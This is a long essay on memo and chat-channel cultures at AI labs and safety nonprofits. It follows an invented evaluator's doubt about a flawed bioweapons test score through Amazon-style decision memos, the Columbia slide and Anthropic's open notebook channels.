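# Memo and internal-document cultures at AI labs and safety organizations

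## What it means for an AI organization to work in writing

AI companies and AI safety charities do much of their thinking and deciding in writing. Staff draft long documents for colleagues to comment on, post unfinished work in chat channels open to the whole organization, and send their managers memos that ask for a decision. An unusual amount of their arguing also happens in writing, including arguments about whether a product is safe enough to release.

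Working in writing matters for safety because the person who first notices a problem is seldom the person who can act on it. A *safety concern* is a staff member's claim that a model, plan or practice may cause serious harm, whether or not the claim proves right. Nobody can tell in advance which concerns are right, so an organization that wants to hear those has to spend time on false alarms too.

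*Frontier labs* are the companies that build the most capable AI models. *Safety nonprofits* are non-commercial organizations that research, evaluate or fund work on the risks of AI. A few of each come up again and again:

- Anthropic makes the Claude models. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it listed on the stock market in November 2026.
- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab.
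- Google DeepMind is Google's AI lab and develops the Gemini models.
- METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do without human help.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, was among the first organizations to study how advanced AI might escape human control.
- Coefficient Giving, which until late 2025 went by the name Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work.

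### Documents, channels and memos

People use long shared documents, several pages of prose in an online editor where readers can comment in the margins, to think something through before anyone has to act. Every two weeks Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, talks to the whole company for about an hour from a three- or four-page document, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* (2026). Staff get accompanying documents to read beforehand, according to a May 2025 profile in Bloomberg Businessweek. In one, Amodei estimated a 70% chance that, within the year, AI would go from a helpful tool to doing most of the company's key technical tasks, such as writing and debugging code. With that estimate in writing, a colleague who thinks the chance is 30% has a specific claim to dispute.

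An *open channel* is a chat channel that anyone in the organization can read and search. Staff sometimes call such channels "public by default", meaning public within the organization. Anthropic and OpenAI both use Slack for workplace chat. Jaime DeLanghe, chief product officer of the company that sells it, says in Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge* that conversations, decisions and work in progress all belong where anyone at the company can see them. A post of a few sentences can show a whole office what its founders value. Ivan Vendrov, who joined Anthropic in a junior role in late 2022, recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that after the company surprised its staff with a sushi chef, a co-founder wrote on Slack the next day that the evening had set the wrong tone and rice and beans would have been better.

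A *decision memo* sets out, in full prose, a question, the evidence and a recommendation, and names the people who must decide. The best known is Amazon's six-page version, which attendees read in silence at the start of a meeting before discussing it. Suppose a lab is about to release a model. In a two-page memo, the head of the launch asks whether to release it on the 24th, gives the results of the safety tests, recommends going ahead, and names three executives who must answer by Friday. Everyone can then see who approved the release and why.

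Newspapers use "memo" far more loosely. In March 2026 the press published a text in which Amodei attacked OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* (2026) calls it a 1,600-word internal memo to more than 2,000 employees. Amodei called it a post when he apologized for it. Venting at length to one's staff differs from asking three people for a decision, and it would be a mistake to judge both by the same standards.

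### Why these organizations write so much

Growth is the most obvious reason to work in writing. Vendrov remembers about forty people on two floors when he joined Anthropic. The company had about 940 employees by the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to the stock-market filing that IBTimes UK cites in *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). At least four in five of them had therefore joined within the previous twenty-one months. OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in the year that a former employee describes in *Reflections on OpenAI*, and by the end of that year the employee had been there longer than about 70% of colleagues. A new employee at a company growing this fast cannot count on sitting near someone who remembers why a test works the way it does, so a searchable channel helps.

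But the same growth makes it impossible to read everything. Drew Bent, who works at Anthropic, fondly remembers a colleague who used to read every Slack message in every channel, and says no human could do that now. *Reflections on OpenAI* describes a company that ran so completely on Slack that its author received about ten emails in the whole job. It says Slack was workable only for people who curated their channels and notifications.

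Another reason is disagreement about the value of the research. When the same author asked about OpenAI's plan for the next quarter, he was told there wasn't one. Staff often could not tell beforehand which ideas would succeed, and three or four prototypes of the coding product Codex circulated before the company settled on a launch. A researcher in such a place has to persuade colleagues that a line of work deserves their time. I expect the need to persuade colleagues to be at least as strong at a safety nonprofit, which has no sales figures to help resolve these disagreements.

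Written argument is also biased toward people who argue well. Vendrov had a gut feeling that Anthropic was not doing what mattered, but he could not win any of the arguments and concluded that he needed better arguments.

Distance between offices plays a smaller part. In September 2025 Anthropic planned more than 100 new positions in Dublin, London and Zurich and its first Asian office, in Tokyo, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). When it is 9 a.m. in Tokyo, it is late afternoon the previous day in San Francisco, so a question that needs a meeting can easily wait a day, while people in each office can read a document during their own working hours.

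The last reason is specific to AI. Many of the harms these organizations worry about have never happened, so there are no accident statistics to consult. In a 2022 internal memo, Amodei estimated a 20 to 30% chance that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board, would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it, according to Washington Post reporting excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). Because such a probability can't be measured, colleagues can only examine the reasons behind it, and for that somebody has to write the reasons down.

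### An evaluator's doubt

In the invented example, the lab is three weeks from its release date, and its launch memo relies on a test of whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The model answered 200 questions, a program graded the answers, and the score fell well below the lab's danger line.

An evaluator rereads some of the model's answers and notices that the software cut off the long ones and graded the fragments as failures. She reruns twenty questions without the length limit, and the model passes six that it had failed. Twenty is a small sample, and she picked the questions herself, so the full score might still stay below the threshold. She has reason to doubt the score that the people preparing the launch have, but no corrected score to replace it.

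Something similar happened at Anthropic in February 2025. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, Amodei learned from a Slack message that senior members of the safety team feared the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could help people create bioweapons. The release was days away, and the company was closing a multibillion-dollar investment round. The testers, who were at a security conference, gathered in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts and offered to work through the nights and finish in 72 hours. Amodei, on a video call, told them they would do a bad job that way and should take longer. After almost a week, they concluded the model was less capable than they had feared. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site retelling a TIME article, reports that the release was delayed by ten days.

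The alarm was false and the company still paid for the time to check it, which is about what one would hope for. Two details should temper the comparison, though. The people who raised the concern were senior, and the story reached the public through interviews with executives who come out of it well. The invented evaluator may have neither advantage. Her doubt can disappear in any of these ways:

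1. She never writes it down. She mentions it at lunch, or decides that six questions are too few to bother anyone with.
2. She writes it down, but nobody who can affect the launch reads it. Her post sits in a channel that the three executives do not follow.
3. Someone reads it and does not answer. A manager adds a thumbs-up, means to come back to it, and forgets.
4. Someone answers, but nobody files the answer. The head of testing explains on a call why the length limit is harmless, and the launch memo goes forward with the old score and no mention of her.
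5. The lab files the whole exchange and later deletes it, perhaps under a routine rule on how long to keep messages.

A concern that nobody wrote down is the hardest of these to study because it leaves no record. Vendrov's memoir is a rare source. He lay awake worrying about the character that Anthropic was giving its AI assistant, wrote the worry in his journal, and then discussed it by phone with a stranger from Twitter, even though he describes the company's leadership as very responsive to criticism. Leaders' openness to criticism evidently does not guarantee that a half-formed worry will reach the company's internal documents.

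An investigator who searches the lab's files a year after the launch and finds nothing cannot tell whether the evaluator kept quiet or the lab deleted what she wrote. The lab needs a separate remedy for each problem: a more welcoming channel to encourage people to post, and a complete archive to preserve what they post.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most internal writing stays internal, and what outsiders see of it has passed through somebody's reasons for showing it.

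Current staff mostly talk in public when the company has something to gain. Amol Avasarala, Anthropic's head of growth, told a podcast about an employee who disliked a remark of Amodei's and said so in Amodei's notebook channel, an open channel that one person keeps for opinions and work in progress. A big debate followed, and Avasarala said that the company encourages such challenges, as Gupta recounts in *‘Argue with Dario’*. The anecdote is good evidence that this happened once, over a matter of tone, but it doesn't show whether an evaluator could delay a launch in the same way. Staff who praise a culture in interviews are often recruiting, and they may also hold equity in the company. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth about $98 billion on paper in June 2026.

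Former staff can speak more freely, but still face limits. Vendrov warns that he wrote from memory, that he remembers emotionally intense moments more than others, and that confidentiality agreements limited what he could share. In all such accounts, remarks that go against the speaker's own position deserve extra weight. Vendrov, for example, left unconvinced by the research but still credits the leadership with listening, and Bent praises Anthropic's writing culture but doubts how long it will last.

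Journalists also use anonymous sources. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, cites three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic, who say it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had praised that culture from the stage on the day of the company's stock-market listing. Five sources are not many for a company of more than 5,000, and unhappy people have more reason to call a reporter. They also have reason to stay anonymous, since the former employees who spoke to The Washington Post feared retaliation.

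Leaks show what people actually wrote, but they over-represent conflict. Amodei, for example, wrote his post about the Pentagon within hours of the government's moves against Anthropic. Six days later he said that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", as Financial Express quotes him in *Anthropic CEO apologises for leaked memo criticising Trump* (2026), though an embarrassed executive would say that in any case. The bias is still real, because leaking is risky and few people will take that risk to publish a safety review that went smoothly. Znews, in *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*, relays a former employee's account that Anthropic investigated an earlier leak and dismissed the person it identified as the source.

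Lawsuits reveal documents that no one chose to publish. Amodei's 2022 estimate is in court records, and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has testified under oath about a memo he wrote for the company's board. These records are strong evidence that a document existed and of who received it. But lawyers select what helps their side, and the disputes rarely concern whether an evaluator got a reply.

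Official policies are complete and public, but they only describe intentions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities are. In February 2025, staff could use it to see what would follow if Claude 3.7 Sonnet crossed a threshold. Early in 2026, the company revised the policy and dropped a pledge to stop training models beyond a certain capability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. Readers of such policies need to know which version was in force, and they need another source to learn whether people followed it.

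Experiments can isolate the effect of a single change, which none of this material can do. Researchers have run experiments on how groups share information and when people speak up, usually with students or workers in other industries. The participants seldom have a career or an imminent launch at stake, so the effects may be weaker or stronger among evaluators at AI organizations.

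## Writing a decision memo: Amazon's six pages and what they are meant to fix

An evaluator who decides to put her doubt in writing can add a slide to the launch presentation or write a few paragraphs that end in a request. Amazon has insisted on prose in its senior meetings since 2004, and other companies have copied its six-page memo.

### Why Amazon gave up slides

In 2004, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and the executives who reported to him spent four hours a week hearing from two or three teams. The meetings overran, and the group came to think it was making the wrong kinds of decisions. This account comes from *Amazon Narratives* (2021), in which Sonal Chokshi interviews Colin Bryar and Bill Carr about *Working Backwards*, their book on the company's methods. In 2004, Bryar was Bezos's technical adviser and Carr was helping to start Amazon's digital media business.

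The alternative came from Edward Tufte, a retired Yale professor who studies how people display information. Tufte argued in *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint* that ready-made slide templates usually weaken reasoning and almost always corrupt statistical analysis. He added, in a passage quoted in Rekhi's *The Power of Amazon's Written Narratives*, that bullet lists do more damage the more an analysis depends on causes and comparisons. His remedy was for executives to order everyone to switch from PowerPoint to Word. Bezos emailed his senior team more or less that order on 9 June 2004 (the date is from Stanier's *Writing is culture*, 2026).

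Staff complained that memos were much harder to produce than slides. Bezos agreed, and said that was why he wanted them. The author of a memo has to work out which points matter most and how they connect, whereas slides "give permission to gloss over ideas". In a launch review, a slide can list "score below danger line" and "length limit on answers" as neighbouring bullets without anyone having to say whether the second undermines the first. An author who joins them in a sentence has to show how they relate by choosing a word such as "although", "because" or "so".

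### The Columbia slide

Tufte's best-known example comes from the space shuttle Columbia. During its launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the crew was in orbit, engineers had to judge whether the damage was dangerous. They used a computer model that Boeing had calibrated on much smaller debris and presented the results to NASA on slides. Columbia broke apart during reentry, and all seven astronauts died.

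The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) printed Tufte's analysis of one of those slides in its report. The slide's title said that a review of test data "indicates conservatism". The word described the choice of test models, but a busy manager could easily take it to mean that the wing's protective tiles had a safety margin. The slide spread eleven simple sentences over six levels of hierarchy and used "significant" or "significantly" five times, for effects ranging from barely detectable to fatal. At the bottom, it gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 cubic inches in the tests, so the real debris was 640 times larger than anything in the data behind the model. Later analysis reduced the ratio to 400, which was still far outside the test data.

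The board also criticized NASA's "endemic use of PowerPoint briefing slides instead of technical papers". Agency officials had repeatedly given its investigators slides when they expected technical reports. The board wrote that engineers inevitably lose information when they condense an analysis to fit on a slide, and that each layer of management then shortens the analysis further.

The slide probably deserves less blame than its fame suggests. The engineers briefed a lower-level group for about 40 minutes. By the time the matter reached the managers who ran the mission, it had become a three-minute item that a colleague summarized aloud. Those managers already believed that foam was harmless. They had refused the engineers' request for better pictures of the wing, so the engineers had to prove a danger without the evidence they needed. I doubt that a well-written technical paper would have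 overcome all that, though it would at least have given a worried manager something to find.

Readers of Tufte's website made a related objection. In the discussion under Tufte's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board* (2003), a communications consultant named Karl Keller wrote that the same sloppy thinking would have survived in a Word document. David Glover, an advertising writer, showed that three bullets were enough to say that the tests used small pieces of foam, the piece that struck Columbia was far larger, and nobody knew how much damage it could do. (Glover's bullets were clear, but his figure for the size difference, 10 to 20 times, was wrong.) Tufte answered that the fault must lie in the tool, unless nearly all PowerPoint users are stupid and nearly all users of other methods are not. But the harm may come from hurry, if people use slides when they are rushed or when their boss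 wants only the conclusion.

### From first draft to decision

In Amazon's 2017 shareholder letter, *To our shareowners*, Bezos admitted that the quality of the memos "varies widely". He mostly blamed this on authors underestimating the work, since they think they can write a good memo in a day or two when it may need a week or more. He advised authors to draft the memo, rewrite it, ask colleagues to improve it, set it aside for a couple of days and edit it again. The pause helps the author read the memo more as a stranger would, and colleagues catch gaps while they are still easy to fix, before a dozen people are in the meeting.

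Amazon's memos traditionally carry no author's name, because each comes from the whole team. This may reduce vanity in the review, but one member's doubt appears in the memo only if the team agrees to include it. A lab that copied the rule would need an exception for evaluators who disagree with their team.

Amazon started with four pages and settled on six, which was about as much as a group could read and discuss in an hour. The limit forces authors to choose what to include. When Bryar and Carr took the method to other companies, authors typically began with about 25 pages of raw data. Supporting data goes into appendices, which don't count towards the six pages. Bryar says that nobody has to read them in the meeting, but Kindel (2024), in *How To*, warns authors to expect that people will. Kindel also describes "back-pocket" appendices, which the author prints but hands out only if the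 discussion calls for them. For a safety decision, anything that could reverse the recommendation should go in the main text, because otherwise an author can keep to the page limit and still bury it in an appendix.

Authors can also open the memo with "tenets", the principles the group has already agreed to follow when choices get hard. Anyone who rejects a principle can then say so directly instead of arguing over each of its consequences. Authors can close with answers to the questions they expect. In a launch memo, one of those questions should be how the bioweapons score could be wrong.

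The meeting then begins with silent reading. Bryar remembers this taking about 20 minutes of a one-hour meeting, while Bezos speaks of 30 (Royle, 2026, *Amazon founder Jeff Bezos reveals his formula for running the perfect meetings*). Amazon sets the time aside because executives often fail to read documents beforehand and then bluff. Reading first also stops them from interrupting with questions that the author answers later in the memo. They type comments as they read, and the team can answer the easy ones on the spot. First-time authors often want to talk everyone through the memo afterwards, but Bryar advises stopping them because the group has just read it.

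The group discusses the memo page by page, or each person speaks in turn. Bezos wants the most junior person to speak first and the most senior last. He says that if he goes first, even strong-willed colleagues start to wonder whether they are wrong. I would most want a lab to copy this speaking order, because an evaluator who has just heard the chief executive praise the launch plan needs more courage to mention her twenty questions.

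A good memo ends with a list of the decisions the group has to make that day. The group approves the plan, rejects it or sends it back for more work. Carr's team wrote memos on expensive film and television deals, some of which explained why Amazon should turn a deal down. That habit would suit a lab too, because postponing a model needs written reasons as much as releasing one does.

### Starting with the press release

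For new products, Amazon uses a variant of the memo in which the author writes the press release before anyone builds the product. It grew out of Carr's early work on digital books. He brought Bezos market projections and a financial plan, and Bezos asked where the mock-ups were. The mock-ups left too many questions unanswered, so Bezos had everyone write up their own idea. When some of the write-ups ran to eight pages, he asked for press releases instead.

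All Things Distributed's *Working Backwards* (2006), an early company description of the process, lists four stages. The team writes the press release, then a list of frequently asked questions with answers, then a detailed account of what the customer does with the product, and finally the user manual. Bryar and Carr's *An insider look at Amazon's culture and processes* gives later limits of under a page for the press release and five pages for the questions. Teams often write ten or more drafts and meet with their senior leaders five or more times.

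The form makes teams face hard constraints early. Carr's example is a device that will sell only at $99. If the marketing team learns this after the engineers have designed something that costs $150 to make, the company has wasted the design work. A team that has to put the price in a press release on the first day finds out much earlier. Most of these proposals never become products, and Bryar and Carr count that as a success because rejecting a document costs far less than cancelling a project.

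An AI lab would get less of this benefit from a safety review, because by the time an evaluator tests a finished model, the lab has already paid to train it and saying no is expensive. The form also starts by describing a delighted customer, so it covers dangers only if someone adds questions about them. A lab could ask a person outside the product team to write those questions. One useful question would be "What could make us withdraw this model a week after launch?"

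### The evaluator's doubt, written twice

To put numbers on the invented example, suppose the model passed 52 of the 200 questions, or 26%, and the lab's danger line is 50%. Suppose also that the software cut off 90 of the answers, and that the evaluator drew her twenty from those 90. On a slide, her finding might look like this:

- Bioweapons test complete: 26%, well below the 50% danger line
- Length limit affected some long answers; improvement on small rerun
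- Further review of grading may be useful

Every line is true, but a hurried executive will take the first as the result and the third as an administrative detail. The word "improvement" even sounds like good news, when it means that the model gave more help with a weapon than the lab had thought.

Here is the same finding as a memo to the three executives who must approve the launch by Friday:

> **We should rerun part of the bioweapons test before you approve the launch.** Our reported score of 26% is too low, and I don't yet know by how much. The test software cut off 90 of the model's 200 answers and marked them all as failures. I reran 20 of the 90 without the length limit, and the model passed six. If the rest pass at the same rate, the true score is about 40%, still under our danger line of 50%. The model would need to pass 48 of the 90 to reach the line. I think that is unlikely,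 perhaps a 5% chance, but my sample was small and I chose it by hand. Two people can rerun all 90 in two days. The launch is three weeks away, so this will delay it only if the result is bad. If we skip the rerun and the true score is over the line, we will release the model without the safeguards it needs. I recommend holding your approval until next Wednesday, when we can have the result. I would drop my objection if the model passes fewer than 48, or if we have good evidence that users will face the same length limit and can't get around it by asking the model to continue.

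The memo contains a claim, the evidence for it, the writer's confidence, the downside of waiting, a recommendation and two things that would change her mind. Readers can dispute each part separately. For example, if the head of testing knows that the product will have the same length limit, they can say so in reply to a specific sentence.

They can also check her arithmetic. Six passes in twenty is 30%, and 30% of 90 is 27. Adding 27 to the 52 original passes gives 79 out of 200, or 39.5%. To reach 100 passes, the model needs 48 of the 90, or 53%. For six successes in twenty random trials, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%, so a score above the danger line is only just consistent with her sample. Because she picked the questions by hand, the interval is a rough guide at best. A statistician might argue that her estimate of one chance in twenty is too high or too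 low, and either objection would advance the discussion.

Glover's objection applies here too, because she could have written better bullets, such as "The software cut off 90 of 200 answers and failed them all" and "rerun all 90 before approving the launch." A slide with those two lines would be better than a vague memo. But if she also added bullets for the 48 passes, her odds, the downside of waiting and the evidence that would satisfy her, the result would be the memo with its sentences formatted as bullets.

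### What the memo costs in hours

Suppose twelve people attend the launch meeting. The table compares a full six-page memo with the evaluator's short one. The reading and discussion times for the long memo come from Bryar's account of a one-hour meeting, and the other figures are my guesses.

| Hours of work | Six-page memo | Evaluator's short memo |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 25 | 3 |
| Review by colleagues | 3 (three people, one hour each) | 0.5 (one person) |
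| Silent reading by twelve people | 4 (20 minutes each) | 0.6 (3 minutes each) |
| Discussion by twelve people | 8 (40 minutes each) | 3 (15 minutes each) |
| Total | 40 | 7.1 |

An hour-long slide presentation would take the same twelve hours of attendees' time as the six-page memo. The memo's extra work comes before the meeting, and the author does most of it. That's reasonable when the author wants the company to spend millions, but it is too much to ask of an evaluator with a half-formed doubt, who may decide that six questions are not worth 25 hours of writing.

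The rerun she wants would take two people two days, or 32 hours of work. If the lab required a full six-page memo before considering the request, writing the memo would take more work than the rerun. Six pages should be the maximum for the launch memo, and a page or less should be enough to raise a concern about it.

### How good is the evidence for prose?

Amazon's own people make large claims for written narratives. Bryar says they convey about ten times as much information as slides. Rekhi traces a similar figure, seven to nine times, to the number of words on a page, and adds that people read about three times faster than presenters talk. Carr repeats a former colleague's remark that Amazon's executives are seven or eight times better informed than their rivals. But the number of words on a page doesn't measure how well readers understand it, as the NASA engineers' wordy slide shows.

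Amazon's commercial success doesn't show that the memos work either, because the company was already growing fast when it adopted them and did many other unusual things. Bryar and Carr know the practice firsthand, but they had a book to sell and had taken the method to other companies.

When a reader asked Tufte for independent evidence on how well people learn from slides compared with other methods, he replied that it was PowerPoint that needed a trial, like a new drug. He called the NASA experience "a fairly clean test". His *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science* adds that a second NASA review group, in 2005, also preferred technical reports to slides. The reviewers were experienced and had seen hundreds of slide presentations, so their opinion is some evidence. But they saw those presentations at an agency that had just lost a shuttle, and they had no similar agency that wrote reports to compare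 it with.

The controlled evidence is thin and gives Tufte little support. Moulton, Türkay and Kosslyn (2017), in *Does a presentation's medium affect its message?*, randomly assigned people to present to a mock corporate board with PowerPoint, with Prezi (a rival program), or by speaking alone. Across two experiments, participants rated PowerPoint about the same as plain speech and Prezi higher than both. Neither experiment tested written memos. *PowerPoint® Presentation Flaws and Failures* cites a study by Gunel and colleagues in which students learned more physics from PowerPoint presentations than from chapter summaries. Other researchers have reported that students remember about as much from slides as from other media.

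Learning physics is very different from deciding whether to release a model, so none of this refutes Amazon either. A lab could compare memos with slides directly. It could take the evidence from an old launch, plant a flaw like the 90 cut-off answers, and give it to some groups as slides and to others as a memo with 20 minutes of silent reading, then count how many groups find the flaw. Until someone does this, the case for memos rests on experience and on the plausible idea that writing full sentences exposes gaps in an argument.

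### Slow, and kind to good writers

Amazon's people acknowledge that memos are slow. Using Data's *Six-page narratives* quotes Brad Porter, an Amazon engineer, as saying that teams work for hours on each one. He defends the practice, saying that the writers come to understand their own subject and that senior executives can take in an unfamiliar area in 30 minutes. Carr admits that reading memos for ten hours a day is exhausting.

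That defence works for plans but not for urgent warnings. The concern about Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached Dario Amodei in a Slack message, days before the planned release. If the safety team had spent a week polishing a memo, it would have used up the time it needed for testing. An evaluator should send two sentences immediately and write the memo afterwards.

Chokshi raised another worry with Bryar and Carr, that memos just favor the best writers instead of the best presenters. Bryar answered that the best thinkers write the best memos, and that some of the finest he has read came from people whose first language is not English. Both men also think that memos help a shy engineer with a good idea against a charming speaker with a bad one. I find this more convincing than Bryar's claim about the best thinkers. Executives judge the thinking by the memo, so they will usually mistake a good idea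 in a bad memo for a bad idea, and Bryar would not remember it as a counterexample.

Bezos has a different reply: someone on the team needs to write well, but not necessarily the person with the idea. This is fair for a product team, but the evaluator may be working alone, and against her own team's launch date. Carr also tells a story about Steve Jobs, who ignored a subordinate's repeated warnings about a product and, after it failed, complained that the subordinate had not argued persuasively enough. Carr adds that leaders have a duty to seek out such evidence. Still, a company that sides with Jobs will hear only from its most persuasive employees. Lending the evaluator a good editor for an hour would help.

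Polish can also hide a lack of rigour. Bezos has said that nobody can write a six-page narrative memo without thinking clearly, but that is hard to square with his admission that the memos vary so widely in quality. Even a clearly reasoned memo can rest on bad data. The head of the launch could write six lucid pages around the 26%, and twelve careful readers could miss that the software had cut off the answers, because none of them had looked at the answers. The evaluator found the fault by reading the model's raw output. A lab could put ten randomly chosen answers in the appendix and have the group spend five minutes of the silent reading on them.

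Bezos says that when the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right because the company is measuring the wrong thing. "Usually" is too strong for an AI lab, where false alarms are common. But he concludes only that someone should examine the data, which is all the evaluator is asking for.

### Do AI organizations work this way?

Stanier names two technology companies that adopted the practice, Square and Dropbox. He names no AI lab, but he is only giving a few examples, so the omission is weak evidence that labs don't use it. Amazon develops AI models, and its rule against slides covers the whole company, so at least one AI developer presumably makes some decisions this way.

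It is unclear whether the frontier labs make decisions this way. Amodei's fortnightly talks are based on a written document, which fits Amazon's preference for prose, but their purpose is to inform the whole staff, not to reach a decision. A former employee described OpenAI's reliance on Slack, but a company that relies on chat could run its meetings in almost any way. Someone who attended a lab's last release meeting could easily say whether the group read a document in the room before anyone spoke, and whether that document listed the decisions to be made. If not, the lab's executives are deciding from whatever they happened to read beforehand, even if the lab admires Amazon's memos.

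## Deciding who inside the company can read it: open channels at frontier labs

Once the evaluator has written her memo, she could send it to the head of testing as a direct message, post it in the testing team's private channel, post it in an open channel, or ask for an announcement to the whole company. Even if the wording is the same, her choice affects who can correct her, how frankly they do it, and how many people learn something the lab would rather keep from competitors.

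| Where she puts it | Who sees it | How frankly people write there | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct message | One person, who may be on holiday | Very frankly, including half-formed doubts | Good, though the recipient can copy it |
| Closed group | Perhaps 5 to 50 invited colleagues | Frankly, among people who share the work and the deadline | Good, if someone removes people who change teams |
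| Open channel | Anyone who looks, which may be almost nobody | More carefully, since bosses and strangers may read it | Weak, because any employee can copy it |
| Company-wide post | Nearly everyone | Most carefully, and mostly from leaders | Close to publishing it |

A direct message is the easiest to send. She can ask "does this look wrong to you?" without defending herself in front of strangers, and a colleague can kindly tell her that she has misread the software. But if the head of testing decides that the length limit is harmless, the discussion ends there and nobody else knows it happened. In *The 10 Principles of Slack Maximalism*, the blogger aelerinya argues that a message in a channel is nearly always better, because the rest of the team can add what they know or even solve the problem.

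In this case the most useful reader might be an engineer on the chat product whom the evaluator has never met. He sees her post and replies that users can get past the length limit by typing "continue", which answers a question her memo had left open. She would never have thought to message him, and a closed group would not have included him. Everyone in the testing team's channel understands the test, but they also built it and are working towards the same launch date.

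"Nearly always" is still too strong for safety concerns. Someone who would be mortified to raise a false alarm about bioweapons in front of several thousand colleagues may say nothing if an open channel is the only acceptable place to raise it. She can ask one colleague privately to check her arithmetic, then post in the open channel the same day.

A company-wide post certainly reaches the engineer, but it also takes up everyone else's time. Her memo is about 200 words, which takes most people about 50 seconds to read. If 5,000 employees read it, they spend about 67 hours in total, roughly twice the 32 hours of work that the rerun would take. If a lab allowed every doubt of this size to go to everyone, its staff would soon learn to ignore announcements.

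### The range, from GitLab to need-to-know access

GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, is much more open than any frontier lab. It publishes its staff handbook on the web, where anyone can read how the company runs meetings and handles outages, and can propose corrections. It still withholds some information, such as unannounced financial results and personal information about staff. Sourcegraph, another software company, also put its handbook online, including its rules for chat.

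These handbooks contain settled procedure, while the companies keep most of their staff's daily conversation private. A frontier lab could do the same by publishing who may postpone a release and how quickly they must answer an objection, but not the objections themselves. Outsiders could then hold the lab to its own procedure.

The important choice inside a company is whether people must justify restricting information or justify seeing it. DeLanghe, whose company sells Slack, tells Anthropic that channels should be public unless someone has a specific reason to restrict them. New employees can then read past discussions instead of starting with an empty inbox. Under need-to-know access, people can read a document only if their work requires it. The weakness of this approach is that someone must guess in advance who will have something to contribute, and nobody would have included the chat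 engineer.

Frontier labs do have secrets that would be reckless to share with thousands of people. The evaluator's evidence is a good example, since it consists of questions about making a biological weapon and the model's successful answers. She can divide her finding into three access tiers:

- The whole company can read that the software cut off 90 answers, that the reported score is too low, what she wants done about it, and who will decide.
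- The testing and launch teams can also open the grading code and the list of affected question numbers.
- Only the biosecurity specialists can read the questions and the answers.

The chat engineer can help from the first tier alone. The arrangement does make it harder to check that the six answers were passes, because most readers must take somebody's word for it. A second specialist who has read the answers could confirm this in the open channel. Restricting the entire discussion because part of the evidence is dangerous would be a mistake, though it is probably the easiest choice for a busy manager.

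### Anthropic's notebooks

Anthropic's notebook channels are the best-known example of open channels at a frontier lab. Amol Avasare, the company's head of growth, described them on Lenny Rachitsky's podcast in April 2026. He compared a notebook to your own Twitter feed inside the company. Staff can join the notebooks of people in research or any other department, and he said it is easy to spend a lot of time in them.

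Press accounts differ on who at Anthropic has a notebook channel. Gupta quotes Avasare as saying that "not everyone has one". In the transcript, Avasare says "It's not just Dario, everyone has one", and a few minutes earlier he also said that everyone has these channels. The misquote presumably came from dropping "just Dario", which reverses the meaning. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 about his own channel and did not mention anyone else's. The original interviews therefore support "everyone", but only on the word of one executive, who was speaking loosely. Having a notebook is also different from writing in it every week, and Anthropic has not published a count of active channels.

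Leaders use notebooks to spread their views as well as to hear other people's. Avasare had recently posted about being comfortable leaving money on the table. He says new engineers on his team read it and realized that Anthropic worked differently from their previous employers. He thinks such posts stop a fast-growing company from drifting. They could also help people raise safety concerns. If an executive wrote that she would rather delay a launch than rush a test, an evaluator who read the post would have some idea of how a memo raising a concern would be received.

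The employee who disliked Amodei's remark at an all-staff meeting wrote the objection in Amodei's notebook. People follow a notebook because they are interested in its owner, so an objection in the employee's own notebook might have reached a dozen friends. In Amodei's, it reached him and everyone who follows him, and they could all see whether he replied. The evaluator has the same choice. She can work out what the twenty reruns mean in her own notebook, but when she wants the launch delayed, she should post in the channel that the launch executives read, with a link to her working. Posting there would take more nerve than objecting to a remark that everybody had heard.

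### The fortnightly talk and the long posts

Amodei's fortnightly talk is called Dario Vision Quest, or DVQ. He told Patel that he tried to resist the name because it made him sound as if he were off "smoking peyote". He covers three or four topics from his document, such as models in development, products, the rest of the industry and geopolitics, and then answers questions. A large fraction of the staff attend in person or by video. He values speaking to them directly because so much gets lost when a message passes down six levels of management.

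If all 2,500 people on the staff in February attended, each talk took up 2,500 working hours, more than most people work in a year. There is also time for perhaps ten questions, so an evaluator with a technical doubt about one test is unlikely to get to ask about it.

He covers more in his Slack channel, where he comments on things he has noticed at the company and questions people ask, and writes up worries that appear in internal surveys. The surveys could matter a great deal for safety concerns, because an employee who would never write in the chief executive's notebook can still answer a survey. He says he wants to earn a reputation for telling the company the truth, including about its problems.

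Accounts differ on whether Amodei writes essays for his staff. He told Patel that he "wouldn't say" he did. Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati (2026), in *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, report that he leads through long essays and internal Slack messages, and Founded describes long posts that attract equally long replies. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as an essay. His post on the Pentagon ran to 1,600 words, about twice the length of a newspaper column, and most readers would call that an essay.

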